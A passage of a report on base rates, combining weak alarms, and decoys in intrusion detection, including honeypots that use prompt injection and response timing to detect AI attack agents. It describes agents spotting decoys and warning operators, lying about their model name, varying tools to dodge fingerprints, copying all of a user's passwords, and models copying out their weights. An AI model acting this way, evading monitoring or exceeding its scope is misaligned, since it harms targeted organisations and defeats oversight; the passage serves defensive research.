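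The practitioners Vermeer and colleagues interviewed seem to reason this way without the formula. Several accepted more false alarms for severe threats, where *B* is large, and one was willing to let half of those alarms be false. One organisation's system blocks suspicious traffic automatically, so each false positive interrupts a customer's business. It refused to use commercial rules because they were too noisy. The threshold that Cárdenas and colleagues criticised implicitly weights a missed attack 72 times as heavily as a false alarm, which amounts to acting whenever *p* exceeds 1 in 73, or 1.4%.

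The rule applies to each alarm separately, but analysts have limited time. When more alarms pass the test than a team can check, time spent on one is taken from the others, so it makes sense to start with those where a check averts the most expected loss per minute. *B* is also hard to estimate for rare disasters. If a $50,000 response might avert a loss of $10 million, the threshold is 0.5%, but it falls to 0.005% if the loss might be $1 billion. The decision then depends almost entirely on which estimate is right.

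An operator can also wait for more evidence before responding to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait after an alarm about a user. The best policy is hard to apply in many situations, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted version. In simulations, the simpler version did better than methods often used in practice, including one that acts after a fixed number of alarms.

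Repeated alarms can raise *p* quickly. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and each day an alarm is 20 times as likely for an intruder as for anyone else. The probability that a user is an intruder is then 2% after one alarm, 29% after alarms on two days and 89% after alarms on three. This holds only if the false alarms are independent. If a harmless but misconfigured program sets off the same alarm every morning, the repeats are not further evidence of an intrusion. Waiting for more alarms also gives an intruder time to act. At the supercomputing centre, the hijacked server was scanning other computers within two minutes.

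### Automated triage

Software can help sort alarms. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect attacks by AI agents to produce more signals than defenders can handle, and recommend that AI companies work with defenders to develop and test automated triage. A language model can read an alarm, look up the machine and summarise the case in seconds, at any hour. But the model is a second detector, with its own detection rate and false positive rate, and its base rate is the first detector's precision, the share of that detector's alarms that are real attacks.

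Suppose a detector raises 10,000 alarms a day, ten of them real, and a triage program passes on 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. Analysts then receive about 209 alarms, of which 9.5 on average are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the work falls from 833 hours a day to 17, and precision rises from 0.1% to 4.5%. The program also dismisses a real alarm every two days on average. It cannot recover attacks that the first detector missed, but an operator could use some of the time saved to lower the first detector's threshold and catch more of them.

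It is uncertain whether language models reach such error rates on real queues, because most available measurements are of related tasks. *HIDBench* tested language models as detectors on individual computers and found that precision varied enormously between recordings. In *ContextBuddy*, an AI aid that pointed participants to the relevant features of an alert raised the share of correct judgements from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut the time per alert by about a quarter, to 142 seconds. A second version of the aid did not improve accuracy.

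The test also contained far fewer false alarms than a real queue. Participants misjudged all of the detector's false alarms without the aid and judged 53.8% of them correctly with it. If 98% of the alarms in a queue were false and these rates held, people using the aid would be right about 55% of the time. Judging from the percentages, each of these rates appears to come from only about 13 judgements.

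Triage programs can also perform worse when real attacks are rare. Teuwen and colleagues tested DeepCASE, a neural network that groups each alert with earlier ones about the same computer. Analysts label samples from clusters of similar groups, and the program gives each new alert the label of the nearest cluster, or returns it to a person if no cluster fits. The researchers added 616 alerts from ten replayed attacks to the 24.5 million harmless alerts from the educational network, a ratio of about 1 to 40,000. The more harmless alerts outnumbered real ones, the worse the program's classifications and explanations became. Switching off noisy rules beforehand helped, so rules still need to be managed even when triage is automated.

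Human decisions are an imperfect standard for training or testing such programs. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working centre real alarms from their own queue. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could seldom give a correct reason.

Errors in automated triage are hard to find because nobody reads the alarms that the program dismisses. In the example above, one dismissed alarm in about 19,600 is real. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to read about 59,000 randomly chosen dismissals to have a 95% chance of finding a real alarm. Replaying known attacks through the whole system, as Teuwen and colleagues did, takes far less work, but it doesn't test how the system handles unknown attacks.

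## How separate weak signals can be combined

At a low base rate, one alarm is rarely enough to act on, so an analyst looks for more evidence, which can come from other detectors, other networks or later actions by the same intruder. How much each new signal adds depends mainly on whether it could have the same harmless cause as the earlier ones.

### Multiplying the odds

The odds form of Bayes' theorem extends to several signals, with one likelihood ratio (LR) for each:

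odds after the signals = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Suppose 2 events in 100,000 are intrusions, as in Axelsson's scenario, and a detector has a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its alarms have a likelihood ratio of 700. The odds of an intrusion start at about 1 to 50,000, and one alarm raises them to 0.014 to 1, a probability of 1.4%. If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds rise to 9.8 to 1, or 91%. If the second detector raises no alarm, the probability falls to 0.4%, because a missing alarm is less likely for an intrusion than for a harmless event.

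Much weaker signals can achieve the same result in larger numbers. Ten independent signals, each only three times as likely to appear in an intrusion as in a harmless event, would raise the odds of an intrusion from 1:50,000 to slightly better than even.

The formula is exact only if each ratio takes the earlier signals into account. For the second alarm, the relevant false positive rate is the share of the first detector's false alarms that also set off the second detector. That share can be high, because a harmless event such as a new backup program sending a lot of data to an unfamiliar address may set off both. If it is half, the second alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and raises the probability only from 1.4% to 1.9%.

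| Share of false first alarms that also trigger the second detector | Likelihood ratio of the second alarm | Probability of an intrusion after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 700 | 91% |
| 1% | 70 | 49% |
| 10% | 7 | 9% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.9% |

The second detector's overall false positive rate can be 0.1% in every row, so testing the two detectors separately would not show which row applies. Finding out requires running both on the same harmless traffic and counting how often both flag the same event.

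Requiring two alarms also means missing more attacks. If two detectors each catch 70% of intrusions, and their detections are independent, both will catch only 49%. Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023), in *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity*, ran Snort and Suricata on recordings of staged attacks, using rules from four different years. Requiring both to raise an alarm gave the fewest false positives and the fewest detections, while accepting an alarm from either gave the most of both.

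They also had trouble deciding when two alarms concerned the same event. Snort and Suricata often reacted to slightly different flows of one attack, so matching alarms by time and source port found little overlap. The researchers instead matched them by source address, destination address and destination port. Looser matching finds more real agreement, but on a busy network it also pairs more unrelated alarms.

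### When different judges make the same mistakes

A centre that uses language models for triage might ask several of them and trust a unanimous answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this idea on a different task, deciding how one sentence relates to another. Nine models from seven developers' model families judged 1,000 items, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula that discounts correlated test events also applies to correlated votes:

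9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The nine models were therefore worth about two independent ones. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more models of the same kind would not help much, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

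Choosing better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither study used network alarms, so the correlation in a security centre could be higher or lower. A centre should measure it before treating agreement between models as confirmation.

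### Sequential testing and the port-scan detector

A detector can also collect evidence from one source over time and decide as soon as it has enough. Abraham Wald developed the theory of these sequential tests in the 1940s. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied it to port scans, in which an outside computer tries many addresses to find machines it can attack. The paper's detector is called Threshold Random Walk.

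The detector relies on the fact that most of a scanner's connections fail because it guesses at addresses, while ordinary visitors usually know which server they want and connect successfully. The researchers assumed that a connection to a new local address succeeds 80% of the time for a harmless visitor and 20% of the time for a scanner. A failure is then four times as likely for a scanner, and a success is four times as likely for a harmless visitor. For each outside address, the detector keeps a ratio of the scanner likelihood to the harmless likelihood. The ratio starts at 1, and the detector multiplies it by 4 after a failure and divides it by 4 after a success.

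The operator's target error rates determine the thresholds. For a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01, or 99, and the lower one is 1/99. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64, which is below the upper threshold. A fourth gives 256, and the detector flags the address as a scanner. Four successes in a row clear it. A mixed record takes longer, because each success cancels one failure.

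Wald's argument explains why this threshold limits false alarms. Any sequence of outcomes that reaches the upper threshold is at least 99 times as probable for a scanner as for a harmless visitor. If we add up the probabilities of all such sequences, a harmless visitor's chance of reaching the threshold is at most 1/99 of a scanner's, and therefore at most about 1%. The proof assumes that the model of both groups is correct.

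Jung and colleagues tested the detector on a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, leaving out visitors that contacted fewer than four machines. It flagged 13,867 of 14,103 scanners and 33 of 2,811 harmless visitors, a false positive rate of 1.2%. They also compared it with the scan detectors in Snort and Bro (now Zeek) on a smaller set of 813 scanners that excluded worms and traffic to blocked ports.

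| | Threshold Random Walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Precision | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Average number of addresses tried before an alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The gain in speed is convincing, but the way the detection rates were measured favours the new method. Of the 813 scanners, the researchers had labelled 692 as probable scanners because at least 80% of the machines each one tried to contact had failed to respond as requested. The new detector looks for the same property, and the researchers acknowledge that their argument is "nearly circular".

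The high precision also depends on the base rate. In the larger test, 83% of the computers were scanners. If only one in 1,000 had been a scanner, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 8%. The threshold of 99 applies to the likelihood ratio, which does not reflect how rare scanners are.

An operator can correct for rarity by raising the threshold. In theory this takes few extra observations, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the target's rarity. For a target as rare as Axelsson's intrusions, even odds require a likelihood ratio of 50,000. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 4, so eight consecutive failures are enough, twice as many as before. Ten would raise the probability to about 95%.

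This holds only if a harmless visitor's failures are independent. Of the 33 false positives, 29 were web crawlers, which index pages for search engines, or proxies, which pass on requests for many users. A crawler working through a list of outdated links fails repeatedly for the same reason, so its eighth failure adds little evidence to the first seven. Changes to the defender's network can also make each failure weaker evidence. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that many networks constantly add and remove machines and services. If that raised the failure rate of harmless visitors from 20% to 40%, each failure would only double the odds.

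### The same fingerprint at several networks

Threshold Random Walk follows one outside address on one network. Other evidence appears only when several networks compare their records. For example, they might all look for the same fingerprint, a rare combination of traits such as an unusual sequence of requests. A thousand matches on one network may come from a single misconfigured program, but matches at several unrelated networks are harder to attribute to a local fault, because it would have to occur at each of them.

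If harmless activity produces the fingerprint on a given network one day in 1,000, independently of other networks, the chance that it appears on three particular networks on the same day is one in a billion. But an observer who searches for any match has many chances to find a coincidence. Among 100 networks there are 161,700 possible groups of three. With 10,000 different fingerprints to compare, about 1.6 groups would match by chance every day. Requiring four networks would reduce this to about one group every 25 days.

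Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi (2005), in *Collaborating Against Common Enemies*, measured how often the same attackers target different networks. They collected one to three months of alerts from 1,700 detectors in the United States and Europe. About 20% of the suspicious source addresses at a typical detector also appeared at another one, and these shared addresses accounted for 40% of all alerts. A shared attacker appeared at ten detectors on average and often reached the next network within minutes, so exchanging address lists once a day would have been too slow.

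Detectors fell into stable groups of about four to six that saw many of the same attackers, so each detector had only a few useful partners. In a simulation, detectors that shared alerts only within their group found 95% of the attackers they would have found by sharing with everyone, and 30% more shared attackers than they would have found working alone.

Katti and colleagues had to remove known harmless alarms, such as those from misconfigured machines and file-sharing programs, and then treated the rest as attacks. They couldn't do this for 1,657 of the 1,700 detectors, because the records did not show what had caused the alert. The study therefore shows that different networks receive alerts from the same sources, but not what fraction of those sources were hostile.

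### When a software update looks like a campaign

Unrelated networks often run the same software, which can give them all the same false alarm at once. In November 2025, a faulty update to Microsoft Defender, the security program built into Windows, made computers at York University report threats that weren't there (York University, 2025). The false alerts began on the evening of the 26th and were widespread the next day. The university believed that other organisations had the same problem, and Microsoft confirmed that a later update fixed it. To an observer who only counted affected sites, this would have looked like a sudden, coordinated attack.

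Such faults can also last for years. *Examining the Internet's pollution*, a 2016 conference talk abstract on InfoconDB, describes a bug in the Chinese security program Qihoo 360. For five years, the program sent replies to the wrong Internet addresses while updating.

A shared cause limits how much evidence additional networks can provide. Let *q* be the chance that a local fault produces the fingerprint at one network on a given day, and *s* the chance that something like a bad update produces it everywhere. The chance that *k* harmless networks all see it is

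s + (1 − s)qᵏ.

As more networks report a match, the second term shrinks rapidly while the first stays the same. If *s* is one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio of the matches can't exceed 10,000, whether they come from three networks or 300. For a campaign that affects one day in a million, the probability would remain below 1%.

To tell the two explanations apart, analysts can check whether the affected machines had just received the same update, and whether machines without it also show the fingerprint. Shared software alone does not prove that the cause is harmless, because attackers also choose targets by their software. Katti and colleagues found that the networks in each of their groups tended to run the same type of server, such as mail servers, and to suffer attacks on it.

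### Repeated chances to catch a long campaign

An intruder who stays for weeks has to avoid detection at every step. If each step has an independent chance *d* of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

With *d* at 5%, the chance of detecting at least one step is 64% after 20 steps, 92% after 50 and 99% after 90. A detector that rarely catches any single action can therefore still be effective against a long campaign.

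But a detector also has repeated chances to flag a harmless user. Suppose it flags 1% of an intruder's steps and 0.1% of a harmless user's, so that one alarm has a likelihood ratio of 10. Over 300 steps, it flags 95% of intruders at least once, but also 26% of harmless users. The likelihood ratio of "at least one alarm" is only 3.7. Requiring at least three alarms lowers the detection rate to 58%, but it also lowers the false positive rate to 0.36%, which raises the ratio to about 160. Again, this requires false alarms to be independent.

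Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses repeated chances to ask whether layered defences could withstand huge numbers of AI attackers. In his model, each attacker has to break *m* defences one after another. An attempt breaks the current defence with probability *b*, and a broken defence stays broken for that attacker. The average number of failed attempts is m(1 − b)/b. If each has a chance *d* of exposing the attacker, Lohn puts the chance of getting through undetected at

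(1 − d)^(m(1 − b)/b).

In Lohn's example there are 15 defences, each takes 20 attempts on average to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. An attacker fails 285 times on average and has about a one in 2.2 million chance of staying undetected throughout. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is below 5%. He concludes that small improvements in defence can offset enormous increases in the number of attackers.

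The figure of 5% is too optimistic because the formula uses the *average* number of attempts. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, some attackers will break through quickly, giving the defender few chances to notice them. The chance of breaking one defence before being detected is b/(b + d(1 − b)), or 51%. For all 15 defences, it is about one in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success is about 99%.

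Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction. Each additional defence roughly halves an attacker's chance, so increasing the number of defences from 15 to 22 would bring the overall risk back below 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% would reduce the risk to about 1%, although Lohn's formula gives one in 100 million.

The more serious limitation is that the model assumes independent chances of detection. If one attacker in 1,000 uses a method that the detectors cannot pick up, 100 of the 100,000 will never trigger an alarm, however many attempts they make. The defences can also share a weakness, for example if they all accept the same stolen password. The model also leaves out false alarms. A defender who detects 5% of hostile attempts still has to distinguish the real alarms from the false ones and remove the intruder in time.

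Lohn was more pessimistic in a December 2025 article, summarised in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), where he warned that layered defence breaks down against adaptive attackers operating on a large scale. But *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), a revised version of the paper, still concludes that layered defences have some chance of holding.

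### Agents that vary and spread their actions

Combining signals works best when an attacker repeats the same behaviour and a single observer can see the repetition. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect neither condition to hold for AI agents. An agent can change its tools and methods from one target to the next, so a fingerprint from one network may not match anything elsewhere. In 2025 Google documented malware that used a language model to rewrite its code every hour, so a fingerprint of that code would be out of date before most organisations had shared it.

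Agents can also divide a campaign between several cloud services, networks and AI companies' models. Anthropic could uncover a campaign against about 30 organisations in September 2025 because the attackers ran it through its own Claude Code. Other attackers have already combined models from different companies, so each company sees only part of the activity.

The port-scan detector shows how much evidence can be lost this way. If one address makes 60 failed connections, the detector flags it after four. If 60 addresses make one failed connection each, the detector scores each address separately, with a ratio of 4, and none comes near the threshold. Jung and colleagues recognised this weakness and suggested combining these weak signals afterwards. Multiplying the 60 ratios would give overwhelming odds, but only if the observer had an independent reason to group the connections. If the observer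 picked 60 failures out of millions because they seemed to form a pattern, the coincidence is a result of the search.

It is unclear how completely agents can avoid repeating themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite early research suggesting that agents leave some recognisable traces, but expect the traces to be short-lived. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens a panel of judges but might help defenders, since agents built on similar models may also make similar choices when they attack. Nobody has shown that this similarity is strong enough to link attacks on real networks. Legitimate agents use the same models, so a trace of the model alone would not indicate an attack.

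Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that AI companies, cloud providers and network operators pool their signals through a common exchange. Existing arrangements for sharing warnings often cover only one industry or country, while an agent campaign could span many. Pooling recovers evidence that would otherwise stay hidden when a campaign is divided among participants' systems, but it also combines every participant's false alarms. Signals from decoys are easier to pool because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy.

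## Decoy systems and unused addresses as sensors

A decoy doesn't require a model of normal activity. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to a server that does no work, or to log in with a password that belongs to no one, so the normal level of activity is zero and almost every contact is of interest. The method goes back at least to 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who was breaking into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

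### What each sensor records

The simplest sensor is a network telescope, a block of Internet addresses that no computer uses. Equipment at its edge records every packet that arrives and usually answers none. Most connections require a reply before the sender transmits any content, so the telescope records little more than the sender's address, the port and the time. Some of the packets are replies rather than attempts to connect. When attackers flood a server with packets that carry forged return addresses, the server replies to those addresses, some of which are in the telescope.

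How much a telescope catches depends on how senders choose their targets. Each random address a sender tries is another chance to hit the telescope, so the formula for repeated chances to catch an intruder applies. A block of 65,536 addresses is one part in 65,536 of the 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older of the two address systems in use. A scanner that tries 100,000 random addresses has a 78% chance of hitting the block. A campaign against 30 organisations would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of hitting it if it picked addresses at random, but almost none in practice, because attackers who choose their victims go to addresses where something is running.

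A honeypot is a decoy system that responds to connections. Low-interaction honeypots imitate a login prompt and perhaps a few commands, while high-interaction ones run a real operating system and let defenders watch what intruders do. A planted credential is a password or access key that gives no access but triggers an alert when anyone tries to use it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe how Grafana Labs, a software company, discovered a real attack when an intruder tested stolen access keys, one of which was a decoy.

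| Sensor | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network telescope | Sender's address, port and time | What the sender would have done next |
| Low-interaction honeypot | Passwords tried, commands typed, files uploaded | Anything beyond the imitated functions |
| High-interaction honeypot | The whole course of an intrusion | Intruders who recognise it and leave |
| Planted credential | Which credential, when and from where | Most of the intruder's methods |

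Planted credentials can also catch an organisation's own AI agents. *Honeypots for AI Agents* recommends leaving false keys where a misbehaving agent on a programmer's computer would look for real ones. Legitimate agents do so many things that their normal behaviour is hard to define, but keys unrelated to the task are easy to define. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that any agent touching a decoy outside its scope is by definition exceeding its limits. That is too strong if reading the file sets off the alarm, because a well-behaved agent may open credential files while collecting background for an ordinary task. An alarm that responds only to *use* of the key avoids most of these false positives, but a colleague on a shared machine may still find the key and try it for real work.

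### The base rate among contacts

Almost every contact with a decoy on the open Internet is unauthorised but routine. *Finding Signal in the Noise* (Bodolay, 2026) describes a single honeypot that produced eight million log records from 14,000 addresses in a few months, much of it from automated scanners that repeat the same actions on every device that answers. One group of 34 addresses stood out because they were active on the same days, stopped together for up to two weeks, and sent identical requests. Bodolay concluded that they were probably a botnet looking for more machines to infect. Faulty software also contacts addresses it has no reason to reach, as happened with the Qihoo 360 update bug.

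The precision of a decoy therefore depends on what its operator wants to detect, as did the precision of the alert queue that Yang and colleagues studied. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that honeypots produce almost no false positives, which is right if the operator wants to detect any unauthorised contact. For an operator looking for AI agents, nearly all contacts are false positives, and a second detector is needed, as in triage, to pick out the small share that come from agents.

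### Palisade's honeypot

The best-known attempt to measure that share comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI systems. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) built on Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that imitates a server accepting SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer and run commands. They ran it on ten addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that suggested sensitive systems, and had it listed on search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

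They then added text that only a language model was likely to act on. They put it in the login message, the output of common commands and some files. It contained instructions to do something extra before continuing, such as running a made-up command that included the name of the first US president. Placing instructions in material that a model reads while working is called prompt injection. An ordinary attack script does not interpret the text, so it carries on as before.

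A person could also follow the instructions, so Palisade used response time as a second test. The researchers' own agents usually responded within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read, think and type. Palisade calls a visitor that follows the instructions a potential agent, and one that follows them quickly a confirmed agent.

Over about three months ending in January 2025, the honeypot logged 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, or about one per million attempts. The table shows the effect various error rates would have had at that base rate, assuming all eight were real agents and the test caught them all.

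| Test is wrong about one non-agent in | False finds | Share of finds that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,131 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 813 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 81 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.8 | 91% |

Palisade's test must have had a false positive rate far below one in 10,000, because it flagged only eight attempts in total. Even if all eight were false positives, the rate was about one in a million. Few detectors have such good evidence of a low false positive rate, and this evidence required no labels. But the count doesn't determine the test's precision, because an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce all eight detections without any agents.

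At least one of the eight detections was probably a false positive. The visitor in that session followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person. Another session had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests, although the researchers could not get the visitor to reveal its original instructions.

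Later counts cover more attempts but add little information. A copy of the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* shows 16.6 million attempts by December 2025, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 are attempts rather than separate attackers. They came from seven addresses, three of which made ten of the attempts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the total had passed 21 million by early 2026, with the numbers of potential and confirmed agents unchanged.

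The honeypot had received more than four million further attempts without detecting an agent, even though agents were becoming more capable and more common. At the earlier rate, it would have detected about 3.7 agents on average, with about a 1 in 40 chance of detecting none. If repeated attempts from one address count as a single detection, that chance rises to about 1 in 6, so the absence of detections may have been luck. Newer agents may also have stopped responding to the bait.

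### Comprehension, speed and regularity

Response time alone would have been nearly useless for finding agents. Reworr and Volkov found that most ordinary bots also responded within 1.7 seconds, so a fast response can at most double the odds that a visitor is an agent. Regular timing is also weak evidence, because scripts are regular too. Following a written instruction is much stronger evidence. If half of all agents do so, and no more than one in a million other visitors does, the likelihood ratio is about 500,000. Speed becomes useful only after a visitor has passed the comprehension test, because the main alternative to an agent is then a person.

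Drosera, an open-source honeypot for websites, makes this distinction by scoring each visitor separately for automation, signs of a language model and hostility. Request rates and timing count only towards automation, so a scanner can be obviously automated and still score zero as a language model. The language-model score rises only if a visitor identifies itself as an AI or acts on a notice, invisible to people, that asks automated visitors to register and state their purpose. Trent (2026), in *Let's Build Together*, describes the program as early work and asks for help finding its mistakes.

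Drosera's documentation calls compliance with the notice a proof, but a crawler that collects anything resembling a web address could also request the registration page without understanding the sentence containing the address. A statement of purpose would be harder to explain as the work of such a crawler. Anyone who knows the test can also write a script that passes it. A script with a stored answer to Palisade's question would look like a confirmed agent because it would respond quickly. Drosera gives every visitor a different code, which defeats stored answers but not a script that copies the code from the page.

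The overall false positive rate also does not separate scripts from people. Scripts make up most of the traffic and almost never pass. Human intruders can read the text, and nobody has measured how often they do what it says, whether out of curiosity or because they have pasted the screen into a chatbot. If people make up a larger share of visitors, as they might at a decoy deep inside a company's network, the false positive rate will rise.

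Agents can also fail the test by ignoring the bait or recognising it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a published prompt injection on agents built on five recent models, in 30 simulated attacks on a decoy. The injection instructed each agent to report which model it was. The agents sent 27 reports, which would have been enough to show that a language model was present, but none contained the model's true name. Every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection during the attack. In 12 of the 21 runs where the decoy's network name had not already revealed its purpose, the agent went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operator, who could then avoid the decoy.

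The researchers' alternative is a decoy that offers something an intruder wants, such as access keys, but releases it only to a visitor that names its model during the connection and writes a few short notes justifying the request. An agent must therefore understand and follow the decoy's instructions to get anything. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the request as hostile during the attack. An operator can still tell an agent to lie. When the researchers gave six models a false name to use, the models used it in 92% of runs, although a program that compares writing styles still identified the right model in 77%.

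In a larger evaluation with 15 models, the combined method identified the correct model about 90% of the time. Every attacker was an agent, so the base rate of agents was 100%, and the result does not show how often the method would mistake a script or a person for an agent. Pasquini and colleagues also put a few of their decoys on the Internet. The decoys recorded real attacks, including one by an agent whose model and software the researchers had not tested, but the paper does not give the number of visitors needed to calculate a rate.

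### High precision, low coverage

A decoy records only the activity that reaches it. An agent that attacks a chosen company may never touch a decoy on the open Internet, and one that does may fail the comprehension test. The share of campaigns an operator detects is the product of the probabilities of touching a decoy and then passing the test. If 1% of agent campaigns touch one of the operator's decoys and half of those pass, the operator detects 0.5% of campaigns, even if every detection is correct.

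With coverage that low, finding nothing is weak evidence that no campaign is under way. If a sensor has probability *c* of detecting a campaign, finding nothing multiplies the odds that one is under way by 1 − *c*. At 0.5% coverage, odds of 1 to 10 become about 1 to 10.05. Palisade's 14 finds are also a poor guide to the total number of agents, because nobody knows what share of agents would have visited a poorly protected SSH server. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that attackers with more valuable targets may use methods the decoy would not record.

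Coverage can be much higher inside a network, where an intruder has to explore to find anything. In an experiment by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, described by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, professional testers attacked a network of decoys and real machines. They aimed 52% of their commands at decoys, and only one of about 60 participants correctly identified a decoy. Agents may become harder to fool. Cordeiro and colleagues, cited by Pasquini and colleagues, built an agent that recognised open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed specific clues, compared with 19% without them. Decoys built for one site have no widely known clues to list, but they cost more.

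### The case for more agent honeypots

In their May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue for many more honeypots designed for agents, mainly because data is lacking. Laboratory tests measure what agents can do, but not how many attackers use them, for what, or with which models. Even rough estimates from real attacks would improve on what a handful of research projects can provide.

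They also suggest placing decoys where a random scan would not reach. An agent operating outside human control would probably need computing power, cloud accounts or money, so the decoys would sit near computing clusters, stores of cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. AI companies could plant files that look like model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to catch a model trying to copy itself out. These decoys would extend coverage and also raise the base rate of interesting contacts, because they would receive far fewer routine scans.

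A decoy server with a default password attracts many visitors, but a capable agent may find it suspicious. Hidden instructions reveal more than passive recording does, but they are more likely to drive the agent away. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that defenders use their own agents to check whether a decoy is convincing. Their cost estimates vary widely with the design.

| Decoy | Setup | Running cost per year |
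|---|---|---|
| Planted credentials | $50 | $1,200 |
| Imitation devices inside a network | $600 | $4,000–5,000 |
| Bundle of more than 20 honeypot programs | $300–2,200 | $13,000–14,000 |
| Palisade's honeypot | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Real operating system for studying intruders | $67,000–115,000 | $61,000–120,000 |
| Amazon's MadPot, with tens of thousands of sensors | $5–15 million | $11–30 million |

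They ask governments and philanthropists to fund public research into which designs and tests work, and suggest that governments become early customers for commercial products. They also ask existing honeypot operators to add simple tests for agents. This last proposal looks like the quickest, since the operators already have sensors receiving traffic.

Adding sensors would raise the number of finds but not their precision. If 10,000 addresses received traffic like that of Palisade's ten, they would log about eight billion attempts in three months, and a test that wrongly flags one visitor in a million would produce about 8,000 false finds. Attackers can also cause false finds deliberately. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks in which attackers fed the domain names of legitimate security firms into research honeypots, and other defenders then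 blocked those firms.

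## How ordinary AI agents change the background traffic

A decoy has no legitimate users, so any agent that turns up there is worth investigating. On a working network, employees and customers use most of the agents. These agents write code, compare prices and check bills, and a detector has to classify all of this as harmless.

### Four separate questions

An alarm about "AI activity" can conflate four questions: whether the activity is automated, whether a language model is directing it, whether the people entitled to permit it have done so, and whether it does harm. Four cases that security companies described in 2026 show how much the answers can differ.

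| Case | Automated | Directed by a language model | Authorised | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program tries stolen passwords at a marketplace under an AI agent's name | Yes | No sign of it | No | Yes |
| A personal agent checks a customer's phone bill while posing as an ordinary browser | Yes | Yes | By the customer | No |
| A coding agent copies all of a user's stored passwords to a file in order to read one | Yes | Yes | Only in general terms | Exposes the passwords |
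| A fraudster sends an e-mail that uses an AI company's name as bait | Unknown | Unknown | No | Yes |

The marketplace and phone-bill cases come from *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026), which reports data from the security company Cequence. The other two come from *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), which analyzes alerts at customers of the security company Intezer.

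*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites estimates that bots produced 51% of web traffic in 2024 and that AI companies' bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. Few of those bots were agents. In HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic*, four crawlers that collect pages for AI companies made up 64% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, and a program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users made up another 32%. Two named browsing agents together accounted for 0.6%. That breakdown identifies programs by the names they report, so it misses agents that pose as ordinary browsers.

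Agents have since become common enough to study in large samples, and most of what they do is routine. Of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence sampled across five industries in mid-October 2026, 85% only read pages or compared products. About one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account, which are actions an impostor could use to do damage.

Finding an agent is evidence of harm only if agents are more common in harmful sessions than in harmless ones. Suppose agents account for 5% of harmful sessions on a network and 0.1% of harmless ones. Finding an agent then multiplies the odds of harm by 50. Once employees adopt agents and 5% of harmless sessions also involve them, finding one no longer changes the odds, even if the detector never mistakes anything else for an agent.

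### Coding agents and old intruder rules

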